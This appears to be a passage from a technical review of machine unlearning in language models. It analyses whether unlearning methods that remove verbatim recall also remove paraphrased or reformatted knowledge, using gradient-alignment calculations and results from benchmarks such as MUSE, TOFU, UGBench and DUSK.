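Across the seven unlearned models, the Pearson correlation between the verbatim and knowledge scores on the forget set is about 0.66. It falls to about 0.61 without the gradient ascent and NPO models, which have collapsed. Spearman's coefficient falls more, from 0.85 to 0.60, because each collapsed model has the same rank on both scores.

Verbatim recall and knowledge of the forget set have a correlation of 0.66, while knowledge of the forget set and knowledge of the *retain* set have a correlation of about 0.96, or 0.91 without the collapsed models. A model's general ability to answer questions about news therefore predicts how much it still knows about the forgotten articles much better than how well it recites them.

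Holding retain-set knowledge constant lowers the correlation between the verbatim and knowledge scores. The verbatim score correlates at about 0.58 with retain-set knowledge, so the partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.66 - 0.58 \times 0.96}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.58^2)(1 - 0.96^2)}} \approx 0.46,$$

where the final value comes from the unrounded coefficients. Without the collapsed models it drops to about 0.31.

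Seven points are too few to estimate any of these numbers precisely. The standard 95% interval for a correlation of 0.66 with seven points runs from about $-0.19$ to 0.94, and it assumes that the points are independent draws from some population of methods, which they are not. A single method can also change the result substantially. Leaving out RMU, which has a far higher verbatim score than the others, raises the correlation from 0.66 to 0.89. The other six verbatim scores range from 0 to about 8, all below the reference's 20.26, so they vary little, which makes any correlation with knowledge hard to measure.

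The individual rows show more firmly than the coefficient that a large loss of verbatim recall doesn't have to bring a comparable loss of knowledge. NPO+KLR removed 89% of the original verbatim score but only 22% of the knowledge score, and SimNPO removed 86% and 31%. Both models recite the articles less well than the reference model, which wasn't trained on them, but answer questions about them considerably better. They also lost knowledge on the retain set, 19% for NPO+KLR and 33% for SimNPO, so the smaller loss isn't selective. Gradient difference comes closest to a targeted effect, with knowledge losses of 62% on the forget set and 37% on the retain set. The reference model lost 51% on the forget set and nothing on the retain set.

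MUSE's two scores come from different tasks, so these rows do not test paraphrasing. A few different tokens early in a continuation can change the rest of the passage. A method that only disrupts long recitation would therefore lower the verbatim score without changing the knowledge score, even if every paraphrase had become just as hard to continue as the original.

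## Why one weight update reaches both the exact and the reworded prompt

The unlearning objectives don't include the reworded prompt, but training on them changes weights that the model also uses to answer it. When an update makes "Valparaíso" less likely after "Where was Maren Oskeli born?", the effect on "Which city is the novelist Maren Oskeli originally from?" depends on gradient alignment, which is how much the weight change that lowers the answer's probability after one prompt also lowers it after the other. For a small update, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

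### One small step

Let $x$ be the training question, $x'$ a rewording and $y$ the training answer, and write

$$g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x), \qquad g' = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x').$$

Each gradient has one entry per weight and points in the direction that raises the answer's log-probability fastest. Gradient ascent unlearning steps the opposite way, changing the weights by $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. To first order, any quantity changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the change in the weights, so

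$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx -\eta\, \|g\|^2, \qquad \Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x') \approx -\eta\, g \cdot g'.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives the fall on the reworded prompt as a share of the fall on the exact one:

$$\frac{\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x')}{\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)} \approx \frac{g \cdot g'}{\|g\|^2} = \cos(g, g')\, \frac{\|g'\|}{\|g\|}.$$

Suppose the two gradients have equal norms and the cosine between them stays constant over many small steps. The model initially assigns the answer a probability of 0.90 on the exact prompt and 0.50 on the reworded one (log-probabilities of about −0.1 and −0.7), and unlearning continues until the log-probability on the exact prompt has fallen by 3.

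| | Exact prompt | Reworded prompt, cosine 0.8 | Reworded prompt, cosine 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fall in log-probability | 3.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability after | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.27 |

At a cosine of 0.8, a tester would find recall gone for both the exact and the reworded prompt, but at 0.2, the reworded prompt keeps more than half of its original probability.

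The model's last layer shows where alignment comes from. This layer gives each token $v$ a score $u_v \cdot h$, where $u_v$ is a vector of weights for that token and $h$ is the list of activations at the current position. If $p_v$ is the resulting probability of $v$ and the answer is a single token $y$, the gradient with respect to $u_v$ is $(\mathbf{1}[v = y] - p_v)\,h$. The last layer therefore contributes

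$$(h \cdot h')\left[(1 - p_y)(1 - p'_y) + \sum_{v \neq y} p_v\, p'_v\right]$$

to $g \cdot g'$, with primes marking the values for the reworded prompt. The bracket is always positive, so the contribution is positive whenever $h$ and $h'$ point in broadly similar directions. Two questions that put the model in a similar state just before it names the city will share part of their gradient. The lead-in that teacher forcing supplies in both cases adds to this similarity.

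Training can also change the alignment. Including several wordings of a fact in the training data may increase it. Memorization sinks, neurons reserved during training for individual sequences, are meant to keep memory of those sequences separate from everything else the model learns.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Large steps change the norms as well as the cosine. If we consider only whether the model names the right city, the gradient of $\log p$ equals $(1-p)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The factor $(1-p)$ is 0.1 on the exact prompt and 0.5 on the reworded one. If the log-odds gradients have equal norms, $g'$ starts out five times as long as $g$, and even at a cosine of 0.2 the first step lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount. The ratio of the two lengths then shrinks as the exact answer becomes less likely. If we track the log-odds until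 the exact prompt's probability falls to 0.045, the reworded prompt's probability is about 0.26 for a cosine of 0.2, close to the earlier estimate. For a cosine of 0.8 it is 0.015, a third of the earlier estimate and lower than the exact prompt's probability.

Retain terms can remove the part of the update that the two prompts share. Split the gradients into $g = s + e$ and $g' = s + e'$, where $s$ is common to both and the three parts are orthogonal. With $\|s\|^2 = 0.8$ and $\|e\|^2 = \|e'\|^2 = 0.2$, the cosine is 0.8. If training on the retain set cancels half of $s$, the weights move along $\frac{1}{2}s + e$. The exact prompt then falls in proportion to $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ and the reworded prompt to 0.4, so the ratio drops from 0.8 to 0.67. If training cancels all of $s$, the exact prompt still falls, though more slowly, and the reworded prompt doesn't change. Complete cancellation is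 unlikely for Oskeli because the retain set contains nothing about her. It can cancel only what her questions have in common with questions about other novelists, such as the skill of answering with a birthplace.

The model's reply also depends on the competing answers. Under greedy decoding, where the model always outputs its most likely token, a fall of 0.5 in log-probability leaves "Valparaíso" with a probability of 0.55 on the exact prompt, so no other city can be more likely. The same fall on the reworded prompt leaves it at 0.30, so the model would output a city at 0.35 instead. A test that counts correct replies could then show that reworded recall had disappeared and exact recall was intact, even though log-probability fell equally on both prompts.

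### Related facts and similar examples

*UIPE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same geometry to logically connected facts, such as "Patient John has been diagnosed with diabetes" and "Patient John requires regular insulin injections." Let $v$ be the total change in the weights from unlearning the first fact, and $R$ the cosine between the two facts' gradients. Since $v$ initially lies along the first fact's gradient, its component along the second fact's gradient has length $\|v\| R$. Unlearning the diagnosis should therefore also weaken the fact about insulin.

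To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o invent 12 people with 10 attributes each, and wrote two question-and-answer pairs per attribute, one for the target fact and one for the related fact. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on both sets, then ran ten epochs of gradient ascent on the targets alone. Word overlap with the correct answers also fell on the related questions, but stopped falling towards the end. They argue that this plateau occurs because, once the model has forgotten the target fact, the gradient for that fact no longer corresponds to where the model stored it, so further steps no longer reliably weaken the related fact.

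Their method, UIPE, amplifies the weight change already made, $v$, instead of taking more steps. It sets the weights to $\theta_0 + (1 + a)v$ for some $a > 0$. In the first-order account, this multiplies both falls by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Applied after the eighth epoch, UIPE lowered the scores on both target and related questions, so the plateau was not just a floor in the word-overlap score. It also slightly reduced general ability. On TOFU, UIPE helped less as the forget set grew. With 10% of the authors to forget, it improved three methods only slightly and did not improve the fourth.

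The experiment is consistent with the projection argument but doesn't establish it. Wang and colleagues rely on earlier work for the claim that related facts have aligned gradients. All 12 people were in the forget set, so the drop on related questions could partly reflect a general loss of ability to answer personal questions. They also found that unlearning was harder when the model had learned the related facts as well as the targets, and concluded that the model was reconstructing the targets by inference. Twice as much training on the same people may instead have fixed the targets more firmly. The experiment also didn't measure gradient alignment for paraphrases, which is probably higher than for related facts because a paraphrase shares the answer as well as the subject.

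Updates made to unlearn one example can also affect others with no logical connection to it. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) found that while a model unlearned one batch of forget examples, its loss rose on others it had not yet processed. The activations for those examples also drifted from their original values, which suggests that the model changed as a whole.

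Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, found a limit to this spread in a translation model with 220 million parameters. They ran gradient ascent on 512 sentence pairs that the model had seen 100 times each. Similar pairs that it had seen once in training also became less distinguishable from unseen text. Similar pairs from outside the training data hardly changed, which suggests that similarity alone doesn't spread the effect. However, the measure compares an example's loss with the losses on other unseen sentences, so it wouldn't detect a change that made all unseen sentences harder to predict by a similar proportion. A paraphrased question about Oskeli falls between the seen and unseen pairs, because the model has seen the fact but not the wording.

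### Why exact recall can fall alone

A model has to get every token right to reproduce a text exactly, but it can reveal where Oskeli was born with any sentence that contains "Valparaíso". If unlearning multiplied the probability of each correct token by 0.9, the chance of generating a particular 100-token passage would drop by a factor of about 38,000, while the chance of a one-token answer would drop by a tenth. This may partly explain why verbatim scores on MUSE News fell so much further than knowledge scores.

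The same thing can happen in a short answer. The log-probability of "Maren Oskeli was born in Valparaíso, Chile" is a sum over its words, so its gradient is a sum too, and most of the terms come from words that carry no information about the birthplace. If the log-probability fell by 3, each of the first five words could account for 0.6 of the fall and the city for none. The whole answer would then be about 20 times less likely, but the model would still give "Valparaíso" the same probability after "Maren Oskeli was born in".

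Di Gennaro and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method MASC that makes this gap explicit. For each position in the forget answer, they compute a restricted probability, which is the training token's probability divided by the combined probability of that token and its $k$ strongest alternatives. Their Proposition 1 states that if the restricted probability is at most $q$ at $m$ or more of the answer's $T$ positions, then

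$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \le q^{m}.$$

The restricted probability is at most $q$ at the $m$ controlled positions. The ordinary probability divides by a larger total, so it is also at most $q$ there. It is at most 1 at the remaining positions, so multiplying the probabilities across all positions gives a bound of $q^m$ for the full answer. For a 20-token answer with 16 controlled positions and a threshold of 0.5, the bound is $0.5^{16}$, or about 0.000015.

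The four uncontrolled tokens can have any probability and might be the ones that spell "Valparaíso". Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the bound does not control recall under paraphrase, although MASC also improved forgetting on paraphrased questions in their experiments. They write that a guarantee for paraphrases would require defining forgetting in a representation that stays the same when the wording changes.

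Even for exact recall, the bound covers only random sampling. If the training token has probability 0.4 and three alternatives have 0.2 each, the restricted probability with $k = 3$ is 0.4, which satisfies the threshold even though the training token is still the most likely one. If this holds at every controlled position and the other four tokens are also the model's first choices, greedy decoding will reproduce the whole answer.

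### Are memorised examples easier or harder to unlearn?

If exact recall depends on memory of one particular example, how easily such memories can be unlearned affects whether a model first loses recall on the exact prompt or on reworded ones. Two lines of research reach opposite conclusions about how easy these memories are to unlearn, one based on a theory of how examples overlap and the other on comparisons with retrained models.

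Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, conclude that memorised examples are easier to forget. They consider a model that has fitted its training data perfectly, so that every example's gradient is zero. The first-order formula then predicts no change at all, and the outcome depends on curvature. Let $w$ be the displacement from the trained weights and $H_i$ the matrix of second derivatives of example $i$'s loss, so that the gradient near the trained weights is about $H_i w$. Unlearning with a retain term then follows

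$$w_{k+1} = \left[I - \eta(1-\lambda)\,H_{\text{retain}} + \eta\lambda\,H_{\text{forget}}\right] w_k,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on forgetting and the two matrices come from the current batches. If the expected squared length of $w$ grows without limit, the model leaves its old solution, and Chang and Khanna count this as successful unlearning. If the retain and forget examples curve the loss in the same directions, the two terms work against each other and the model tends to stay where it is. Chang and Khanna measure this overlap in curvature with a quantity they call coherence.

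In the data model, each example combines a signal common to all examples with its own random noise. A network that has learned the signal has similar curvature for every example. If it has memorised the noise instead, the curvature lies along a different direction for each example, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Memorisation should therefore lower coherence and make it easier to leave the old solution. The theorem behind this step is weaker than the intuition, because it compares only upper bounds on coherence at the two extremes of signal strength. Ignoring unspecified constants, these bounds differ by at most a factor of two.

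The two experiments are small. One used a two-layer network and 50 artificial examples, half of them to be forgotten (the forget set). Networks that fitted the training data but did badly on new data, a sign of memorisation, also had the highest forget-set loss after 90 unlearning steps. The other used ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Chang and Khanna added noise to the images to force more memorisation. After 450 steps, the average forget-set loss was 2.5 at the lowest noise level, 2.9 at the middle one and 5.6 at the highest. The standard deviations were between 1.3 and 2.3, so only the highest level clearly differs from the others. A collapsed model would also have a high forget-set loss. Chang and Khanna note that verbatim memorisation in large language models may involve other mechanisms.

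Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, found that highly memorised examples are harder to unlearn. Their memorisation score is an example's cross-influence on itself, or how much training on it raises the chance of classifying it correctly. From each of two image datasets they took three forget sets of 3,000 images, with the lowest scores, the highest scores and scores near 0.5. They judged unlearning by the gap in accuracy, $d$, between the unlearned model and a retrained reference on forget, retain and test data:

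$$\text{ToW} = (1 - d_{\text{forget}})(1 - d_{\text{retain}})(1 - d_{\text{test}}).$$

ToW (for "tug-of-war") is 1 for a perfect match. For most methods it was lower the more memorised the forget set was.

Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as success. Suppose a model classifies every image in two forget sets correctly, and a model retrained without them gets 97% of the barely memorised images right and 10% of the highly memorised ones. On the first set, doing nothing leaves a gap of only 3 points. On the second, a method that cuts accuracy to 40% has removed 60 points but is still 30 points above the target. The highly memorised images are easier to unlearn if success means a large drop in accuracy, and harder if it means matching the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this. Several methods cut accuracy substantially on the highly memorised images and left it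 high on the barely memorised ones. Methods that train the model on wrong labels caused the largest drops, and unlike the others they scored better on highly memorised sets. The two positions are largely compatible, and Khanna has co-written a paper on each side, including *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025), which endorses Zhao and colleagues' finding.

Chang and Khanna compare whole models that memorised to different degrees, while Zhao and colleagues compare examples within one model. Both find that overlap between the forget and retain sets makes unlearning harder, but they disagree on whether memorised examples overlap less. Zhao and colleagues measured overlap in the activations just before the classifier's last layer and found it relatively high at every level of memorisation. Chang and Khanna's theory uses curvature instead, so this result doesn't refute it, but it casts doubt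 on treating memorised examples as isolated.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, as Liu and colleagues point out about the work of Zhao and colleagues. The translation model that Baluta and colleagues studied is closer to the language models this report covers. Besides sentence pairs, its training data contained planted random ten-character strings, which a model can only memorise. One pass of gradient ascent, 16 updates over 512 examples, brought the sentence pairs down to the lowest possible score but left the random strings noticeably more likely than unseen ones. The strings took more steps to unlearn, but unlearning them reduced translation quality much less.

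The slower forgetting seems to conflict with Chang and Khanna's results, in which the noisiest models forgot fastest. The difference may arise because Baluta and colleagues used no retain term. Unlearning one sentence pair therefore helped to unlearn the others along shared directions, while unlearning one string had little effect on the other strings. In Chang and Khanna's experiments, which used a retain term, training on retained data opposes movement along the shared directions, so isolated examples keep more of their advantage.

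These studies measure overlap between different examples, and that overlap can be low even when two wordings of the same question overlap almost completely. Oskeli's telephone number, for example, would be an arbitrary string with little connection to anything in the retain set, but the gradients for a question about it and for a paraphrase of that question might have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Unlearning would then remove both exact and reworded recall of the number and do little other damage, however many steps it took.

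## Comparisons of unlearned models on exact and reworded prompts

If an exact prompt and its reworded version share much of their gradient, recall on both should fall together during unlearning, though not always by the same amount. Several groups have tested this on unlearned models by publishing paired scores, one for the training wording and one for another wording or format. They don't report correlation coefficients, so the coefficients below are calculated from their tables.

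### Where both scores fall

Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open language models, on all of TOFU and then unlearned 10% of the authors with either SimNPO or their own method, MASC. They measured ROUGE on the training questions and on paraphrased questions. For the models before unlearning, they fitted each score to a power law

$$s(N) = C N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The exponent was 0.269 for exact recall and 0.111 for reworded recall. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters therefore roughly doubles the exact score but raises the reworded score by only a third.

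Some of that growth is unrelated to the facts in TOFU. Before fine-tuning, when the models could not have known the invented authors, the exact score already rose from 0.198 in the smallest model to 0.425 in the largest, and the reworded score rose from 0.198 to 0.405. Larger models are better at writing text that resembles a TOFU answer. But the two scores were within 0.03 of each other at every size before fine-tuning, so the difference in their growth must come from the fine-tuning. This difference may still overstate the difference in knowledge, because a model that answers a paraphrased question correctly in its own words gets a lower ROUGE score.

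After unlearning, neither score grows with size any longer. The table compares the fitted scores with those of the same models before training on TOFU.

| Model size | Never fine-tuned, exact / reworded | After SimNPO, exact / reworded | After MASC, exact / reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.32 |
| 7 billion | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.38 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.29 |

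Di Gennaro and colleagues write that the 7-billion-parameter model's exact score was close to the maximum of 1 before unlearning, so its score fell by about 0.6. The fit gives the smallest model a score near 0.5 before unlearning, so its score fell by only about 0.1. Unlearning removed the extra exact recall that the larger models had gained from fine-tuning.

The unlearned models probably retain little knowledge of the forget set. The smallest model scores almost twice as high after unlearning as it did before it was trained on TOFU, but it has also learned how TOFU answers are phrased, as would a reference model retrained without the forget set. The scaling study has no such reference for Qwen2.5. In the same paper's main TOFU experiment, a Llama-2 model retrained this way scored 0.40 on the training questions, about the same as the Qwen models after unlearning.

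After unlearning, the correlation between the two scores across the four model sizes is not useful, because the scores show hardly any trend with size. The fitted exponents are all within 0.05 of zero, and the fits explain less than half of the variance.

Both scores also fell on MUSE Books, the Harry Potter part of MUSE, where Di Gennaro and colleagues ran the same seven methods as on MUSE News.

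| Model | Verbatim score, forget set | Knowledge score, forget set | Knowledge score, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.70 | 47.12 | 69.13 |
| Retrained reference | 14.45 | 30.29 | 68.74 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 41.23 |
| SimNPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 47.79 |
| NPO+KLR | 0.00 | 23.34 | 67.74 |
| RMU | 11.05 | 22.37 | 60.76 |
| MASC | 0.90 | 30.90 | 65.30 |

Plain gradient ascent and plain NPO scored zero on every measure. The five models that still work all score below the reference on verbatim text, and at or below it on questions about the novels. MASC comes closest to the reference on the questions. Its model lost 99% of the verbatim score and 34% of the knowledge score, while the reference lost 86% and 36%. The smaller fall in MASC's knowledge score does not show a failure to generalise, because the reference's knowledge score fell by about as much, so equal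 percentage falls on the two measures would have been the wrong target.

A model can score zero on both tests and still retain some of the information. When Di Gennaro and colleagues rounded the weights of the SimNPO model to four bits, its verbatim score on the novels rose from 0 to 71.27 and its knowledge score from 0 to 33.99. This suggests that at least part of the earlier drop in both scores came from suppressing the information rather than removing it.

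### A gap that existed before unlearning

Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind UIPE) make the best-known claim that exact and reworded recall differ after unlearning. In *Erasing Without Remembering*, they conclude that current methods typically erase only the exact expressions in the forget set and leave paraphrases intact. Their benchmark, UGBench, covers 13 methods and three datasets: TOFU, ZsRE (real-world facts used to test model editing), and a set of questions about Harry Potter. They used TOFU's own paraphrased questions and had GPT-4 reword each Harry Potter question.

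The table gives the average probability of the answer, as a percentage, for several methods on Llama-2-7B. The TOFU columns show results for unlearning 5% of the authors. "Instruction only" leaves the weights unchanged and tells the model to behave as if it knew nothing about the subject. DPO, the preference-training method that NPO is based on, here trains the model to answer "I do not know". The task-vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the weight change from the original weights. ULD trains a small assistant model to memorize the forget set and subtracts its predictions. PerMU is Wang and colleagues' own method.

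| Method | TOFU, training question | TOFU, reworded question | Harry Potter, training question | Harry Potter, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 14.6 | 12.3 | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Instruction only | 90.2 | 64.2 | 99.7 | 94.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 83.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 | 66.1 |
| NPO | 84.4 | 61.5 | 65.1 | 63.1 |
| DPO with retain term | 87.1 | 65.4 | 81.6 | 78.0 |
| Task vector | 78.7 | 59.8 | 69.6 | 66.2 |
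| ULD | 97.8 | 64.0 | 73.2 | 69.8 |
| PerMU | 39.2 | 30.1 | 56.4 | 56.6 |

On TOFU, every existing method leaves both exact and reworded recall far above the retrained reference, and the gap is wider for exact recall. These models have therefore not erased even the exact expressions. After gradient ascent, recall is 83.4% on training questions, 69 points above the reference, and 60.2% on reworded questions, 48 points above. Wang and colleagues adjusted the learning rates to keep general ability comparable across methods, and every method ended with a higher utility score than the reference, which suggests that they used mild unlearning settings.

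Wang and colleagues don't report scores from before unlearning, so their results can't show whether unlearning affected the two wordings differently. The nearest substitutes are the scores of models that hardly changed. ULD's model still gives the training answer a probability of 97.8% on the original question, but only 64.0% on the reworded one. The instruction-only model, whose weights were not changed, shows a similar drop. Most of the gap between the wordings was therefore probably there before unlearning. Gradient ascent may have lowered the probability less on reworded questions than on training questions, or by about the same proportion. If the original model gave about 64% on reworded questions, the relative fall was about 6%. If it gave 71%, the highest value for any of the methods, the fall was 15%, which is about the same as on the training questions, assuming that those started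 near 99%, as Di Gennaro and colleagues found for Llama-2.

The Harry Potter results are clearer because the instruction hardly affected the model, which still gave the right answer a probability of 99.7% on the training question and 94.8% on the reworded one. Gradient ascent cut these probabilities by 31% and 30%, NPO by 35% and 33%, and PerMU by 43% and 40%, so exact and reworded recall fell by similar amounts under each method.

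Across the twelve methods other than the instruction and PerMU, the Pearson correlation between the two Harry Potter probabilities is about 0.997. Across all 13 existing methods on TOFU, it is 0.78, or about 0.51 with utility held constant. Adding PerMU as a fourteenth point raises the 0.78 to 0.96 because PerMU is so far from the others. Many of these methods are variants of one another, so the correlations are weak evidence about other models.

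Averages can also hide exceptions. Wang and colleagues give one example of a ULD model that had to forget which genre the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti writes in. The model answered the training question with travelogues, but when asked a paraphrase it gave the training answer, French literature. Unlearning seems to have blocked the answer for only one wording, but one example can't show how often that happens.

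Rewording the question made hardly any difference when the answer was reworded too. On the 40-question version of TOFU, Wang and colleagues measured the probability of reworded correct answers after the training question and after a reworded question. These were 17.5% and 17.9% for DPO, and 13.5% and 14.7% for the task-vector method. Wang and colleagues take these probabilities as a sign that the knowledge survives, but it's hard to say whether 17% is high without the corresponding figures for the original model and the reference. The comparison does suggest that the training question mainly helps the model recall the training phrasing of the answer, and helps less with the fact itself.

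### Pushing one method harder

PerMU shows what happens to both scores as one method gets stronger. For each forget question, the method runs the model twice, once normally and once with random noise added to the tokens that name the subject. With the name scrambled, the model can no longer look up what it knows about the person and falls back on guesses that fit the grammar. If $x$ is the question and $x'$ its noisy version, PerMU then trains the model towards

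$$p(y \mid x') - C\, p(y \mid x),$$

where $C$ sets the strength of forgetting.

Suppose the model gives "Valparaíso" a probability of 1.00 for the clean question about Maren Oskeli and 0.05 for the noisy one. With $C = 0.1$, the target is $0.05 - 0.10 = -0.05$. In the loss as Wang and colleagues write it, this negative target, though not a valid probability, acts as gradient ascent on that token with a weight of 0.05. With $C = 0.4$, the target is $-0.35$, so the weight is seven times as large. Plausible alternatives that become more likely under noise keep positive targets, which gives the model other answers to output.

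Wang and colleagues varied $C$ on a smaller model, Phi with 1.3 billion parameters, using the 40-question forget set. All values are percentages.

| $C$ | Probability, exact | Probability, reworded | ROUGE, exact | ROUGE, reworded | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 36.5 | 29.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 50.5 |
| 0.1 | 27.1 | 22.8 | 46.3 | 40.0 | 50.1 |
| 0.2 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 37.6 | 38.8 | 47.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 24.6 | 25.8 | 39.7 |
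| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 12.8 | 15.4 | 31.9 |

As $C$ increases, both probabilities fall and the gap between them closes. Utility drops little up to $C = 0.2$, so general damage can explain only a small part of the fall in both probabilities. Beyond that, utility drops quickly, so the last two rows are weaker evidence about the forgotten facts. Even at $C = 0$, where the training target is just the noisy prediction, exact and reworded recall are not far apart. This makes sense because the method works on the subject's name, which the paraphrases repeat.

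### Refusals, empty replies and changes of format

A method can lower both scores by changing the kind of reply the model gives. In UGBench, DPO with a retain term had the lowest ROUGE on TOFU of all the existing methods, with 36.6 on the training questions and 27.8 on the reworded ones. The retrained reference scored 39.6 and 35.8. The model's refusals carried over well to paraphrased questions, but it still retained the information. When given the training answer one word at a time, it assigned the answer a high probability after both the original question (87.1%) and the paraphrase (65.4%).

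Garber and Tirer (2026), in *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning*, describe another method whose typical reply to a forget question is empty. Their models are masked diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several rounds, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. An earlier method for such models, MDU, trains the model to predict an answer as if it had not seen the question. It does so by comparing the model's prediction $q$ for each blank with the prediction $p$ of a frozen copy of the original model whose question is masked out, and minimising the divergence

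$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

Garber and Tirer point out that training with MDU's objective, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, stalls on the words that the model has memorised. Here $q$ is the model's probability distribution and $p$ is the frozen copy's. If $z_k$ is the model's score for token $k$ before scores are converted into probabilities, the gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $q_k\left(\log\frac{q_k}{p_k} - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)\right)$, which approaches zero as the model becomes certain of one token. They reverse the divergence to $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, whose gradient is $q_k - p_k$. Suppose a blank has two possible cities, and the model gives "Valparaíso" a probability of 0.9999 while the frozen copy gives each city 0.5. The gradient on the score for "Valparaíso" is about 0.0009 under MDU's objective and about 0.5 under theirs. They also mask the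 whole answer from the frozen copy, because some of its words can reveal the rest.

Examples from MDU show that forgetting can be uneven even within the training questions. With one setting, a model gave a wrong name when asked for the TOFU author born in Seoul on a given date. When asked where that author, Ji-Yeon Park, was born, it correctly answered Seoul, but the sentence differed from the training answer, so an exact-match score would have missed it.

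Garber and Tirer regard an empty reply as the safest result because it can't leak anything, but it is less informative about what the model knows. An empty reply scores zero on ROUGE however the question is worded, whereas a model never trained on the author would still produce an answer with some overlap. If an unlearned model gives empty replies to both a training question and its paraphrase, this shows that the abstention extends to the paraphrase, but it shows little about what the weights contain.

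A pilot experiment by Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, suggests that refusals may not extend beyond paraphrases. They tested four methods on facts about 200 famous people that the models had learned in ordinary pretraining. The tests used plain questions ("When was Stephen King born?"), fill-in-the-blank sentences and multiple-choice items, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

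Training on questions paired with refusals cut that probability by 58% on plain questions, 34% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and only about 5% on multiple-choice items. DPO behaved similarly. Gradient ascent, which the researchers applied to running text instead of questions, cut it by 49% on fill-in-the-blank sentences and 20% on multiple-choice items, and NPO's effectiveness dropped similarly. Ye and colleagues call this form-dependent bias. They built a larger benchmark, ORT, around it and report that it is widespread among existing methods.

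Multiple-choice percentages are hard to compare with those from other formats because a model that knows nothing can still guess correctly. If there are four options and the original model gives the right letter a probability of 0.80, forgetting the fact completely would lower that to 0.25, a fall of 69%. A fall of 5% is then about 7% of the fall expected from complete forgetting, and a fall of 20% is about 29%. Accounting for guessing therefore narrows the gap between formats for gradient ascent but leaves most of it for refusal training.

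There is also a mechanical reason to expect a gap. In a multiple-choice item the model has to produce a letter, and the unlearning data never made that letter less likely. The last-layer calculation for two prompts with the same answer gave a positive contribution to gradient alignment. If the answers are different tokens, $y$ for the question and $y'$ for the multiple-choice item, the contribution becomes

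$$(h \cdot h')\left[\sum_v p_v\, p'_v - p_{y'} - p'_y\right].$$

The model assigns very low probability to the letter B after "Maren Oskeli was born in", and to "Valparaíso" where it predicts a letter. All the terms in the bracket are then close to zero, so almost no forgetting transfers through the last layer. Any transfer has to come from earlier layers, where the model retrieves the fact before selecting the form of the answer. Gradient ascent's 20% suggests that some transfer does come from these layers.

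Ye and colleagues read the result as a sign that the methods may only overfit to surface tokens. That is plausible, but a multiple-choice item also displays the answer, and recognising a fact takes less knowledge than recalling it. A model whose knowledge had become weaker in every format could therefore fail the plain question and still pick the right option. The experiment also has no retrained reference model, because nobody could retrain a model on data with every mention of 200 celebrities removed.

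Their proposed remedy, Rank-One Concept Redirection, edits the weights so that the model treats one person's name as if it were another's, for example Stephen King's as Donald Trump's. They report that forgetting then generalises across formats much better than with the usual methods. Like PerMU, this method acts on the name. If it makes exact and reworded recall fall together, this may be because prompts containing the name no longer reach the facts, which could still be in the model.

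UGBench has two sets of questions, built from ZsRE, that can test this because they avoid the name. If a model has to forget who Prince Charles's son is, one set replaces "Prince Charles" with "Charles Philip Arthur George", and the other asks who Prince William's father is. A third set keeps the name but adds a step of reasoning, for example by asking for the birthday of Prince Charles's son. The probability of the correct answer stayed high on all three sets. For PerMU, it was 80% with the alias, 57% with the reversed relation and 70% with the extra step, compared with 83%, 70% and 91% for gradient ascent.

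These results are weaker evidence than they seem. They don't include scores on the original ZsRE questions, so the models may not have forgotten the original facts. The retrained reference also has the same scores, to two decimal places, on the alias and reversed-relation sets, even though these contain different numbers of questions. This suggests a copying error.

### Reciting a document and knowing its facts

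DUSK, a benchmark by Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), compares recitation with factual knowledge when some of the facts should survive. It uses five documents, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a news report, about 120 invented professors. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also covers 12 who appear in no other. The model has to forget one document's wording and everything about its 12 unique professors, but it should still know the facts about the 60 shared ones because the other documents contain them too.

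Jeung and colleagues tested nine methods on Llama-3-8B. The verbatim column shows the overlap between the real text of the forget document and the model's continuation (ROUGE-L $F_1$, multiplied by 100). The other columns show ROUGE-L on short factual questions. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most strongly memorised passages, then subtracts a task vector.

| Model | Verbatim overlap | Facts only in the forget document | Shared facts | Facts only in the retained documents |
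|---|---|---|---|---|
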